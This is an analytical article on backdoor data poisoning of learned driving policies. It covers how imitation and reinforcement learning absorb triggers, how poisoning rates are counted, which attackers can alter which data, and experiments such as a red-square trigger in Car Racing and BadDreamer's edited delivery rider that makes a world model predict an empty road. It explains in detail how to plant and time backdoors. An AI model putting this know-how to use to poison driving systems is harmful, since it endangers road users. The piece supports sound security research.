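# Backdoor Data Poisoning in Learned Driving Policies: Threat Models, Poisoning Rates and Realism

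## How driving policies are trained and how a backdoor gets into one

A driving policy is a learned model that turns sensor input, such as camera images and the car's own speed, into steering and speed commands or a planned path. Engineers train it on recordings of people driving, on experience the policy gathers in a simulator, or on both. Anyone who can alter part of that data can influence what the policy learns, and doing so deliberately is called data poisoning. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A trigger can be a patch in the camera image, an object at the roadside or another car's manoeuvre. The car drives normally without the trigger, so a test that doesn't include it won't reveal the backdoor.

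Self-driving cars traditionally divide the work among separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end driving model does all of this with one trained network or a chain of jointly trained ones. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back to ALVINN, a small network from the late 1980s, and Nvidia's DAVE-2 of 2016, which both mapped input directly to control commands. Many newer models output a planned path instead, and some, called vision-language-action models, start from a network pretrained on images and text. The move to end-to-end models matters for poisoning because it leaves fewer hand-written steps between the training data and the car's steering. In a modular car, an error in the sign detector still has to pass through a separately built planner before it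 can affect the steering.

### Copying a driver

Training usually starts with imitation. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, the engineers collect N pairs, each holding an observation $o_i$ (what the sensors recorded) and a target $y_i$ (what the expert driver did next). They then look for the policy whose outputs lie closest to the driver's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the problem as

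$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and the loss $L$ measures the gap between the policy's output and the driver's action. For a policy that outputs a path, $L$ is typically a distance between two paths. For one that chooses among discrete actions it is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the driver took. The training program computes the loss on a batch of pairs, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

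The loss does not represent why the driver acted, so the policy can lower it by using any pattern in the observations that helps predict the action, whether that is a red light or a smear on the lens.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning replaces the driver's example with a score. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe its parts in driving terms. The state $s_t$ is the situation at time t, including the positions of cars and the colour of the lights. The action $a_t$ is a move such as turning or slowing down. The reward $r_t$ is a number, positive when the car gets closer to its destination and negative when it collides. A transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards:

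$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds ahead weighs about 37% as much as one happening now.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, often over millions of interactions, and no developer can allow those errors on a public road. The training therefore takes place in a simulator or in a world model, which is a network that predicts how a driving scene will develop. Xu and colleagues see imitation as a way to get a competent policy quickly and reinforcement learning as a way to refine it. Yang and colleagues describe the same two stages.

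Offline reinforcement learning trains a reward-maximising policy without trials, using a fixed log of past driving. Each entry records a situation, the action taken, the reward and what followed. Unlike behavioural cloning, this method can use the rewards to favour the better driving in the log. But it can't test an action during training to see what happens. If nobody in the log swerved at a certain junction, the training program has to estimate the value of swerving there without an example, and the estimate may be far too high. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the method, identifies this mismatch between the logged behaviour and the learned policy as the key challenge. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a policy trained this way may reach states that the log has no information about.

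An attacker can alter the observations, actions and rewards in a driving log before training begins. Simulator data is generated as the policy drives, so the attacker has to tamper with the simulator or the training run itself.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored policy meets two conditions, which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, state for reinforcement learning and which fit imitation equally well:

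$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

On an ordinary input x, the backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ behaves almost like a clean policy $\pi^{cl}$. If it drove badly on ordinary inputs, its developer would probably reject it. When the function $f_\delta$ adds the trigger to the input, $\pi^{bd}$ behaves like $\pi^{tar}$, the policy the attacker wants. The trigger may be instant, such as a patch visible in a single frame, or unfold over several steps, such as a particular sequence of moves by another vehicle.

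The first condition requires only approximate equality, and some detection work depends on this. Yu and colleagues found that the action probabilities of backdoored policies shift slightly even when no trigger is present.

Other attacks on learned models can look like backdoors from the outside. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes them in its taxonomy. Availability poisoning makes a model worse on everything, which shows up in the usual performance measures. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few inputs chosen in advance, with no reusable trigger. In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for an input that fools an honestly trained model. For example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier misread them. An evasion attacker has to find a weakness the model already has, while a backdoor attacker can choose any pattern and train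 the weakness in, but has to act both on the training data and again when the car is driving.

### Why training produces one

Suppose a policy chooses among a few discrete actions and trains on 10,000 frames. An attacker adds a small mark to 200 frames in which the driver accelerates and changes nothing else. In this dataset the mark predicts acceleration perfectly, because the driver accelerates in every marked frame.

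Suppose the policy, going by the road alone, gives acceleration a probability of 0.7 in those frames. The cross-entropy loss on each is then −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the weights change so that the mark raises the probability to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01. Averaged over all 10,000 frames, the improvement is only about 0.007, but using the mark need not raise the loss on other frames, since no marked frame shows the driver braking or turning. Each training step therefore pushes the weights a little further towards using the mark. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, built essentially this attack in a car-racing video game by adding a small coloured patch to frames where the demonstrator pressed the gas.

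This is called clean-label poisoning because the attacker changes the observations but leaves the recorded actions correct. The attack may fail when the mark appears at a red light, where the policy should brake but the mark is associated with acceleration. No training frame showed the mark in a scene that called for braking, so the outcome depends on how heavily the policy learned to rely on the mark. That reliance may be weak. If the policy already gave acceleration a probability of 0.99 from the road alone, using the mark could barely reduce the loss, so training would do little to strengthen the association.

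An attacker who can also alter the recorded actions gets a much stronger effect. The attacker puts the mark on frames where the driver brakes and changes the recorded action to "accelerate". A policy that relies only on the road might give acceleration a probability of 0.02 on these frames, for a loss of 3.9 per frame, roughly eleven times the loss in the clean-label case. Unless it memorises individual frames, the policy has to use the mark to lower that loss without spoiling its behaviour on unmarked braking frames. The poisoned data also includes the case the attacker cares about, where the road requires braking but the mark is present, and labels it "accelerate".

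According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), methods that work with corrupted labels fail in the clean-label setting because no wrong label forces the network to rely on the trigger. NIST adds that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on clean-label triggers for image classifiers, points out that these attacks are also harder to audit because image and label still agree. In a driving log, the altered action conflicts with the following frames and speed readings, which show the car slowing down while the record has it accelerating. A careful consistency check could catch this conflict, which a clean-label sample would not have.

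Reinforcement learning has no driver's action to copy, but an attacker can create the false association through the reward. If accelerating is highly rewarded whenever the mark is visible, a policy that accelerates at the mark gets a higher total reward, so training favours it. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) did this in *TrojDRL*, leaving the rewards on normal inputs unchanged.

### Counting the poison

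The poisoning rate is the fraction of training items that are poisoned. An item can be a frame, a clip, a whole trajectory or a simulator step, and the choice can greatly change the rate.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 clips with 200 frames each, the driver is accelerating in 20,000 of the 200,000 frames. An attacker marks 50 acceleration frames in each of 20 clips, or 1,000 frames in all.

| Unit of counting | Poisoned | Total | Poisoning rate |
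|---|---|---|---|
| All frames | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| Clips | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Acceleration frames only | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |

Every row describes the same poisoned data. The 2% rate determines how many clips an attacker must get into the dataset, but someone who wanted to make the attack look easy would quote 0.5%.

Published poisoning rates also depend on what they are a percentage of. Kalra and colleagues report poisoning 5% of gas frames, which was 2.31% of their whole dataset because the demonstrator was on the gas in nearly half of it. *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attack on image classifiers, poisons 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. Some attackers add poisoned copies instead of changing existing items, so the rate depends on whether the total includes the copies. Ten copies added to a hundred clean images make 10% of the original set but 9.1% of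 the enlarged one. In a simulator, the total grows for as long as training runs. Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison as little as 0.025% of the training data, which would be 2,500 steps in a run of ten million.

### Counting success

Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It needs a baseline because the model may do the same thing without the trigger. In the racing game, the policy chose gas in about 31% of test frames without any patch.

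A success in this sense is often just one wrong output. Suppose a policy issues ten commands a second, and the trigger causes a false acceleration of 3 metres per second squared in a single frame before the next command corrects it. The car gains 0.3 metres per second and travels 1.5 centimetres too far during that frame. If the trigger stays in view for three seconds, the car gains 9 metres per second and travels 13.5 metres too far, which could easily kill someone at a junction. In either case, a separate safety layer might override the false command before it reaches the wheels.

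Where an attack happens matters as much as how long it lasts. Kalra and colleagues note that a burst of acceleration may do no harm on a straight road, but in a sharp bend it can put the car in situations missing from its training data, where one error leads to another. In their tests, a fixed number of triggers did far more damage when timed for critical moments than when scattered at random.

The meaning of a success rate therefore depends on how the researchers test the model. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded frames and its outputs don't affect what it sees next, so the test can count wrong commands but not crashes. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what its sensors pick up next, as on a real road, so errors can grow or fade. A 95% success rate in an open-loop test is evidence that the backdoor exists, but it provides little information about how often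 the car would leave the road.

### Where the idea came from

NIST credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack, in *BadNets*. They stamped a trigger on some training images, gave those images false labels and trained as usual. Their driving example was a detector for US traffic signs, which they tested on images without connecting it to a car. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. Three versions of the detector, each trained with a different sticker, classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean images they averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data, so a buyer checking them on clean validation data would have had little reason for suspicion. The researchers found groups of neurons in the networks that fired only when the sticker was present.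 They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck to it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) retrained a simulator's steering model to turn slightly right at a certain roadside billboard, and the simulated car ran off the track. Yu and colleagues credit Kiourti and colleagues (2019) with the first backdoored deep reinforcement learning agents. In 2025, Kalra and colleagues published what they call the first analysis of clean-label poisoning of behavioural cloning. The attackers' assumed powers differed across these studies. Gu and colleagues' attacker ran the entire training process, while Kalra and colleagues' attacker could edit the dataset but had no control over training.

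## What an attacker must be able to change

An attacker who can already edit the dataset or run the training starts well inside the developer's pipeline. One who starts outside it has to get through five steps before a car does anything dangerous:

1. Get altered data into the developer's collection.
2. Have that data survive curation, which is the selecting, filtering and reweighting of collected data before training.
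3. Have training teach the policy a link between the trigger and the harmful behaviour.
4. Have the backdoor survive later training and go unnoticed in testing.
5. Present the trigger to a car that runs the policy, at a moment when the behaviour is dangerous.

The attack fails if any one step fails. For example, poisoned clips have no effect on the policy if a curator discards them, and even a flawless backdoor is harmless until someone shows the car the trigger. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of working once the previous ones had worked, the attack would have about a 17% chance of success (0.7⁵).

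Experiments usually assume that the attacker has completed the first two steps, measure how well the model learns the link, and then apply the trigger directly. *BadDreamer* (2026), an attack on driving world models, also assumes that the developer mainly checks quality on clean data and doesn't search exhaustively for rare triggers. The attack success rate from such an experiment covers only the steps that the researchers ran.

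Curation can remove poison even when nobody is looking for it. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the public dataset of that name, selected 15 hours of driving by hand and kept 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about 5.5 hours. Poison scattered at random through those 15 hours would have had slightly more than a one-in-three chance of being kept. *DataS^3* (2025), which uses nuScenes to predict steering, drops every frame in which the car moves slower than 1 metre per second, which would delete any poison meant to make a stationary car pull away.

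But curators also look for unusual clips, which can include poisoned ones. Nvidia trains its vision-language-action model Alpamayo-R1 by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For the second stage, the developers prioritize samples where the model's own preferences disagree with the reward (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). A poisoned sample that contradicts normal driving could well be one of them. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies clean-label backdoors in active learning, where the selection rule decides which items people label. The attacker must also get the altered images past those people.

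### Who can write what

The table lists attackers roughly from least to most access and shows which parts of the training data each can write and whether each can change the policy's weights.

| Attacker | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can alter only the roadside | What passing cars record | Only by provoking drivers | No | No |
| Participant whose own car uploads data | From that car | From that car, by driving it | Only through the driving | No |
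| Annotation worker | No | Normally no | Where workers rate driving | No |
| External data supplier, or someone who compromises a data logger | Yes, in that share of the data | Yes, in that share | If the data includes them | No |
| Publisher of an open dataset | Yes | Yes | If the data includes them | No |
| Publisher of a simulator | Yes | Not the choice, but its effects | Yes | Not directly |
| Publisher of a pretrained checkpoint | Before release | Before release | Before release | Yes |
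| Someone who controls training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The order is debatable in places. An annotation worker can change very little of each record but may handle clips from thousands of cars, whereas a participant can change nearly everything that a single car records. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) assumes a developer who gathers laser scans from owners of self-driving cars. The owners usually label their own scans, so a malicious owner can both plant a trigger and falsify the label.

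A participant could poison a driving policy's training data without forging anything, by repeatedly driving badly beside a chosen object. The video, speed readings and steering would all agree, so a consistency check that could expose an altered action would not detect the attack. A filter for unsafe driving might still remove the clips, and one car's uploads would be a tiny share of a large fleet's data.

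An attacker who controls a supplier or a data logger can do much more. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attack the simple controllers behind cruise control and lane keeping, whose few parameters engineers tune on recorded driving. Their attacker either breaks into the data loggers of test vehicles or corrupts an outside supplier or shared repository, and changes both the recorded commands and the measurements. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds a third route, intercepting data as it moves through the collection pipeline. Attackers with any of this access can keep observations and actions consistent, which makes them the strongest of those who tamper only with a company's private data.

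The publisher of an open dataset controls all of it, but developers may not use much of it. The nuScenes licence allows only non-commercial use, and its 5.5 hours of annotated scenes are tiny compared with the 80,000 hours of internal driving data behind *Alpamayo-R1*. Outsiders can sometimes take over part of a public dataset. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes how an attacker could buy expired web domains that a dataset still links to and serve new content there. This attack works better on collections of web images, such as those used to pretrain vision-language models, than on driving logs, which the publisher usually hosts.

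Attackers may find it easier to release a poisoned checkpoint than to alter training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. 71.6% said that outsiders couldn't access their training data and 6.6% said the data was public, while 48.1% said they fine-tuned models made by third parties. Only about 9% worked for car companies or their suppliers, so the figures are a rough guide to driving. The access they reported also differs from what research papers often assume. Of 32 backdoor papers that the survey used for comparison, 20 assumed an attacker who could alter 10–30% of the training data.

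The survey found that outsiders could reach both the training data and the running model's inputs in only 4.7% of cases. In driving, the inputs are easier to reach because they come from the street. Almost anyone can put something in front of a car, so the attacker's main difficulty is changing the training data.

### Could an annotator do it?

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in simulated driving policies, using the manoeuvres of other cars as triggers. In their threat model, the attacker is a malicious worker at an outside annotation company who has access to the whole dataset but does not control training or know the algorithm. To support this assumption, they point out that the driving dataset nuScenes credits the labelling company Scale AI and that another, BDD100K, used Amazon's Mechanical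 Turk.

Driving companies outsource annotation, but the attack requires changes that annotators don't normally make. Chen and colleagues replace the car's recorded action with the attacker's target action and change the reward. They generate the poisoned trajectories by running attacker vehicles around the victim in a simulator. They also add an equal number of near-miss trajectories, which teach the policy not to react to manoeuvres that merely resemble the trigger. To do all this, an annotator would have to insert whole drives into the dataset.

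In real driving data, the actions come from the vehicle. For *nuScenes*, Caesar and colleagues took steering angle, torque and speed from the CAN bus, the car's internal network. Their annotators drew boxes around 23 classes of object, recorded attributes such as a pedestrian's pose, and wrote captions. An annotator could therefore draw every box wrongly without changing the steering data. *DataS^3* pairs each camera image with a steering angle from the CAN bus, matched by timestamp. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, the future path that a model should predict comes from the driving log.

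In most cases, an annotator can't change the rewards either, because a program computes them from things like progress and collisions. But if the program detects collisions using boxes that people drew, an annotator could keep a crash from affecting the reward by leaving out a box. Chen and colleagues' threat model therefore fits a data supplier, or someone who has broken into the data store, much better than it fits an annotator.

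If an end-to-end model learns to detect objects as well as to drive, a dishonest annotator could still corrupt its detection with false bounding boxes. Planting a backdoor this way is harder than causing general errors, because the annotator can't add a trigger to the images.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing only the labels. They first trained a model on images that contained the trigger, then searched for false labels on clean images that would push a new model's weights in the same direction. Changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small images, gave a 99.4% attack success rate. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points.

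Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 3% of labels changed. A faint pattern across the whole image worked almost exactly as published, with 99.7% success, but a small patch reached only 32.4%, against a published 99.9%. The tests may not have been identical, since Dey and Islam's patch changed nine pixels while Jha and colleagues describe a nine-pixel patch in each corner. On a road, an attacker could create a patch but couldn't easily cover the entire camera image with a faint pattern. The attacker also has to choose which images to mislabel from across the dataset, whereas a single worker labels whatever the company sends, so Jha and colleagues imagine a group of colluding workers. Neither paper tested a driving policy.

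#### Written reasoning and ratings

Annotators gain power when the policy learns from what they write. In *Alpamayo-R1*, they discard clips with illegal or unsafe driving, choose the car's driving decision from a fixed list, and write a short explanation of its causes. The model then trains to produce the explanation and the path together:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{reason}, a \mid o)\big] = \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{reason} \mid o) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \text{reason})\big]$$

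The annotator writes the target for the first term on the right, and the vehicle log supplies the target for the second. Suppose an annotator labels clips containing a certain object "maintain speed, the road is clear", although the driver slowed down in them. A model trained by imitation would learn to write the false explanation while still copying the driver's braking.

The reinforcement learning stage could train the policy to act on the false explanations. In this stage, a second model scores the policy's explanation from 0 to 5 by how well it matches the one in the dataset. A separate reward is 1 if the planned path agrees with the policy's explanation and 0 if it doesn't. A policy that repeated the false explanation "maintain speed" and then maintained speed would score well on both. But a third reward favours paths close to the human driver's and penalises collisions, so the outcome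 would depend on how the developer weighted the three rewards. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

A different annotator reviews every human label, and experienced auditors examine another 10–20%. But people supply only about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 write the rest. Tampering with the labelling model would therefore give an attacker more influence than any one worker has. Jha and colleagues tested a related case, in which a student classifier learned from a backdoored teacher's outputs on clean images. An ordinary backdoor didn't carry over to the student, where its success rate was 0.2%, but labels designed to plant a backdoor succeeded.

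Annotators influence a driving policy most directly through ratings. Expert labellers for *WOD-E2E* scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 at selected moments. *Poutine* (2025) describes a driving model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge after reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 of these rated frames. The ratings in effect served as the model's rewards, so a rater who falsified ten frames would have corrupted at least 2% of the data for that training stage. *VL-DPO* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on the highest-rated human path in each example, so the ratings decide which path the model copies. A dishonest rater could give a bad path the highest rating but could not add a new path.

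### Attacks that also control training

Poisoning rates from different papers are often not comparable, because some attackers supply only data and others run the training as well. In ordinary training, the developer averages the loss over everything in the dataset. With a poisoning rate of $\rho$, this gives

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

At a poisoning rate of 1%, clean data outweighs poisoned data 99 to 1 in the training loss. An attacker who controls training can instead minimise $L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda L_{\text{poison}}$ and choose $\lambda$ freely. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the poisoned data as much weight as if it made up half the dataset, although the poisoning rate is still 1%.

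*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents its attack as data poisoning, but its training objective adds an attack loss with an adjustable weight. An attacker who can only contribute data couldn't carry out this attack unless that weight just reflects the proportion of poisoned data.

An attacker who controls training can succeed far more often than one who can only poison the data. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked four vision-language-action models that control robot arms, trying to make each arm carry out a different task from the one its user requested. All the attacks poisoned 1% of the training data. Two earlier methods that mix poisoned and clean demonstrations in ordinary training succeeded in 8–18% of triggered tests, averaged over four groups of tasks. Huang and colleagues' own method succeeded in 75–80%.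 It updates one set of added weights with clean data and another with poisoned data, then merges them at the end. A developer who had unknowingly downloaded poisoned data would not train this way, so the attacker would have to control the training as well.

The method also tunes the appearance of the trigger object against a copy of the model, so control of training may not explain the whole gap. Making a car swerve takes much less than the long series of correct movements needed to make a robot arm complete a different task, so a data-only attack on a driving policy might succeed more than 8–18% of the time.

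In another robot-arm experiment, *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker access to the training data but not to the model or the training process. The trigger was a slightly unusual starting position of the arm, and the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The attacker altered the recorded actions as well as the starting positions. The attacker's aim also mattered, because the attack counted as successful if the arm simply failed its task.

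Attacks on reinforcement learning often assume much more access. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) compared five earlier attacks, including Kiourti and colleagues', and found that all five interfere with training while it is running. The 0.025% poisoning rate that Kiourti and colleagues reported therefore applies to an attacker who already has access to the training process. Vyas and colleagues also built two attacks in Atari games. One hides in the software component that stores the policy's recent experience, so retraining with the same software plants the backdoor again. The other edits the weights of a finished policy and uses no training data, so its poisoning rate is zero, but the attacker has to get a developer to use the altered file.

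Some attackers don't need to control a complete training record. In *BadDreamer*, the attacker adds a small share of altered video to a world model's training data but can't change any action labels. Altering the video is enough because its later frames serve as the world model's training targets. When the trigger appears, the backdoored model predicts a clear road, and the separate module that plans the car's path fails to avoid the hazard. An outsider who can supply only video may therefore be able to influence how this kind of system drives.

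### Who would bother

Papers on these attacks rarely discuss motive. Zhang and colleagues mention insurance fraud and unfair competition between self-driving companies. Backdoors are poorly suited to insurance fraud. A fraudster needs one crash at a convenient time, with limited damage and someone else to blame, and can get it by braking hard in front of an ordinary driver. A backdoor would take months to prepare, and the targeted car would be filming its surroundings.

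A competitor has the skills and might gain from a rival's repeated failures, but being caught could destroy its own business. A disgruntled employee may already have access to the training system, which would also offer easier ways to do damage. The attack makes the most sense for a hostile state or an extortion group, which could benefit from a dormant fault in thousands of cars. Guo and colleagues suggest a legitimate use for hidden behaviour, in which the owner of a dataset plants a trigger in it and later uses the trigger to check whether someone else's model was trained on the data.

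Someone who only wants to cause a crash has easier options. Chen and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which one car follows a path that makes another car's software, trained on unpoisoned data, mispredict the first car's motion. Burbano and colleagues cite patches on the road that make cars drift out of their lane. These attackers skip the first four steps of the chain and need access only to the road. Dropping an obstacle on the road or cutting in sharply takes no knowledge of machine learning.

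A backdoor takes extra work, but it gives the attacker a dependable fault that they would otherwise have to find. In Burbano and colleagues' cruise-control test, the backdoored controller crashed every time a car sped up and slowed down in a set pattern, while the same attack caused no crashes with a clean controller. Such a trigger can look like ordinary traffic and may work on every car with the same software. Most of the work comes before the first use, so the attack is worthwhile mainly for someone who wants to repeat it.

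An attacker who supplies only data also can't see whether the policy learned the backdoor. The obvious way to find out is to show the trigger to a car on the road, but if the car swerves, the company's engineers may get a recording of the trigger from its cameras.

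## Experiments on policies that imitate human driving

An attacker who supplies only data has to rely on the developer's ordinary training to build the backdoor. Kalra and colleagues tested whether this works for behavioural cloning in Car Racing, a simple top-down video game in which a car follows a winding track. At each step the policy receives a 96 by 96 pixel colour image and chooses one of five actions: gas, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing.

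The demonstrations came from a program that had learned the game by reinforcement learning over a million steps, rather than from a human driver. Kalra and colleagues stamped a red square in the top-left corner of some of the frames in which this program pressed the gas. The square was three pixels wide and covered about 0.1% of the image. They left the recorded actions unchanged and trained a small image network from scratch on the altered dataset.

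Marking 5% of the gas frames with the square, or 2.31% of all frames, was enough to implant the backdoor. The policy chose gas in 96.5% of test frames with the square, compared with 30.8% without it. It averaged 839 points over whole games, and a policy trained on clean data averaged 841. That gap is about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so a developer who judged the policy by its score wouldn't have noticed the backdoor.

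The score stayed roughly level until 70–80% of the gas frames carried the mark, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable at such high rates. A simpler explanation is that at 100% the policy never sees the expert accelerate in an unmarked frame. It can learn to press the gas only when the square is present, and would then hardly move on a clean track.

Less conspicuous marks also worked, but not as well. A patch of random noise, identical in every frame, gave 80.4% control at the same 5% rate. Getting close to full control with this patch required poisoning 20–25% of the gas frames, or roughly 9–12% of the dataset. A patch that only brightened its corner of the image gave 88% control in a separate comparison. Making the red square wider than about five pixels did not increase control further.

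Car Racing may be unusually easy to poison. The car can't steer and accelerate in the same step, so the expert has to alternate between the two, and a single image gives the policy little information about which comes next. A mark that indicates the next action can therefore lower the loss a great deal. Real drivers accelerate while steering, and many newer policies output a path instead of a single command, but Kalra and colleagues tested only discrete actions.

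Replacing the program with human drivers wouldn't necessarily make the attack harder. People drive less consistently, so a policy would predict their actions less accurately from the road alone, and the mark might improve its predictions more. The trigger differs more between the game and a real road than the driver does. In the game, software stamped the same pixels in the same place every time, but a sticker or sign changes size, angle and brightness as a car approaches it. The policy would have to learn all those appearances from the poisoned examples.

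### When the trigger appears

A policy that presses the gas when it sees the red square won't necessarily crash. To measure the damage, Kalra and colleagues let the poisoned policies play whole games and limited themselves to showing the square in 100 frames per game. When they chose those frames at random, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. The policy would probably have pressed the gas in many of those frames anyway.

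They then chose the moments by the policy's own confidence. In each frame, the attacking program read the probabilities that the policy gave to the five actions and computed their entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is close to zero when one action has nearly all the probability. The program added the square only when the favoured action was not gas and the entropy was so low that this action had a probability above 99.9%. In practice this selects situations such as a sharp bend, where turning is the only sensible choice and accelerating takes the car off the track. The method therefore picks the states where the policy is most certain, although Kalra and colleagues describe them in their discussion as states of high uncertainty.

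| Patch | No trigger | 100 random frames | 100 chosen frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

The average score of −4,732 has a standard error of 1,179 over 100 games, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11,800 points between games. Normal scores are near 850, so a minority of games with enormous losses must have pulled the average down. The average score with the noise patch better reflects a typical game. It fell by about a third and has a standard error of only 16.

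A roadside attacker couldn't time the trigger this way, because the program needs access to the policy's probabilities in real time and has to write into the camera image. Anyone who could alter the image could show the policy whatever they liked. But an attacker can guess without the probabilities that a sharp bend is a bad place to accelerate, so placing a physical trigger there might achieve some of the same effect, although the study didn't test this.

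### A world model that loses a rider

*BadDreamer* moves from a game to real driving video, and from a stamped patch to something that could appear on a street. The target is an open-source system in two parts. VaViM is a world model that continues a front-camera video, and VaVAM is an action module that plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of the scene. The attack works as follows:

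1. The researchers divided nuScenes video into windows of eight frames, with four frames of context and four of future. This gave 28,130 training records and 6,019 validation records.
2. In some windows they edited an oncoming delivery rider, dressed in yellow, into the context frames. They matched the rider's size, position and lighting to the scene.
3. They left the future frames untouched. The rider had never been in the original scene, so the real future showed a road without one.
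4. They fine-tuned VaViM on a mixture of clean and edited windows.
5. They froze VaViM and trained VaVAM's action part on ordinary, unaltered paths.

VaViM converts video into a sequence of tokens $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and learns to predict each future token from those before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_{i \in \text{future}} \log P_\theta(q_i \mid q_{<i})$$

The loss is low on clean windows when the model predicts that visible road users stay in the scene, and on edited windows when it predicts that the yellow rider vanishes. The model can achieve a low loss on both by learning that only this kind of rider disappears.

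The action module learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a path. Training mixes a recorded path $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ to give $A^\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture and VaViM's representation $H$, and learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the path. To plan a path, it starts from new noise and follows the directions it predicts. Apart from a route command such as "turn left", the network's only information about the road is $H$. If $H$ represents an empty road, the path will suit an empty road, even though every path in VaVAM's training data was correct.

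The main test used windows in which the rider appeared in all four context frames. The researchers counted how often the rider was missing from all four predicted frames, how often the planned path continued when the vehicle should have slowed down or yielded, and how often both happened.

| VaViM's training data | Rider missing from prediction | Path carries on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
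| 2.5% poisoned windows | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned windows | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The attack succeeded less often when the rider was visible in only some of the context frames, so the backdoor depends partly on the rider being visible for long enough. In the 5% setting, the rate for both failures together dropped from 86.2% to 64.8%.

The clean system failed in about one window in eight, already a high rate for a car, and the backdoor added roughly 74 percentage points. On ordinary video, the poisoned versions scored slightly better than the clean one in the realism of the predicted frames and the accuracy of the planned paths. The poisoning is unlikely to have improved them, and the difference may just be variation between training runs. A developer comparing the versions on clean data would still have had no reason to prefer the clean one.

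These rates also allow a rough check on how the error reaches the path. In the clean system, VaVAM carried on in about 66% of the windows where VaViM lost the rider, but in only 6% of those where it kept the rider, which supports the idea that the planner acts on what the world model predicts. At the 2.5% setting, however, the rider survived in 13.8% of the predictions, and VaVAM still carried on in every one of those windows. One possible reason is that VaVAM takes the internal representation as input rather than the finished picture, and the representation may have been wrong even where the picture showed a rider. A prediction also counted as keeping the rider if the rider was visible in just one of its four frames.

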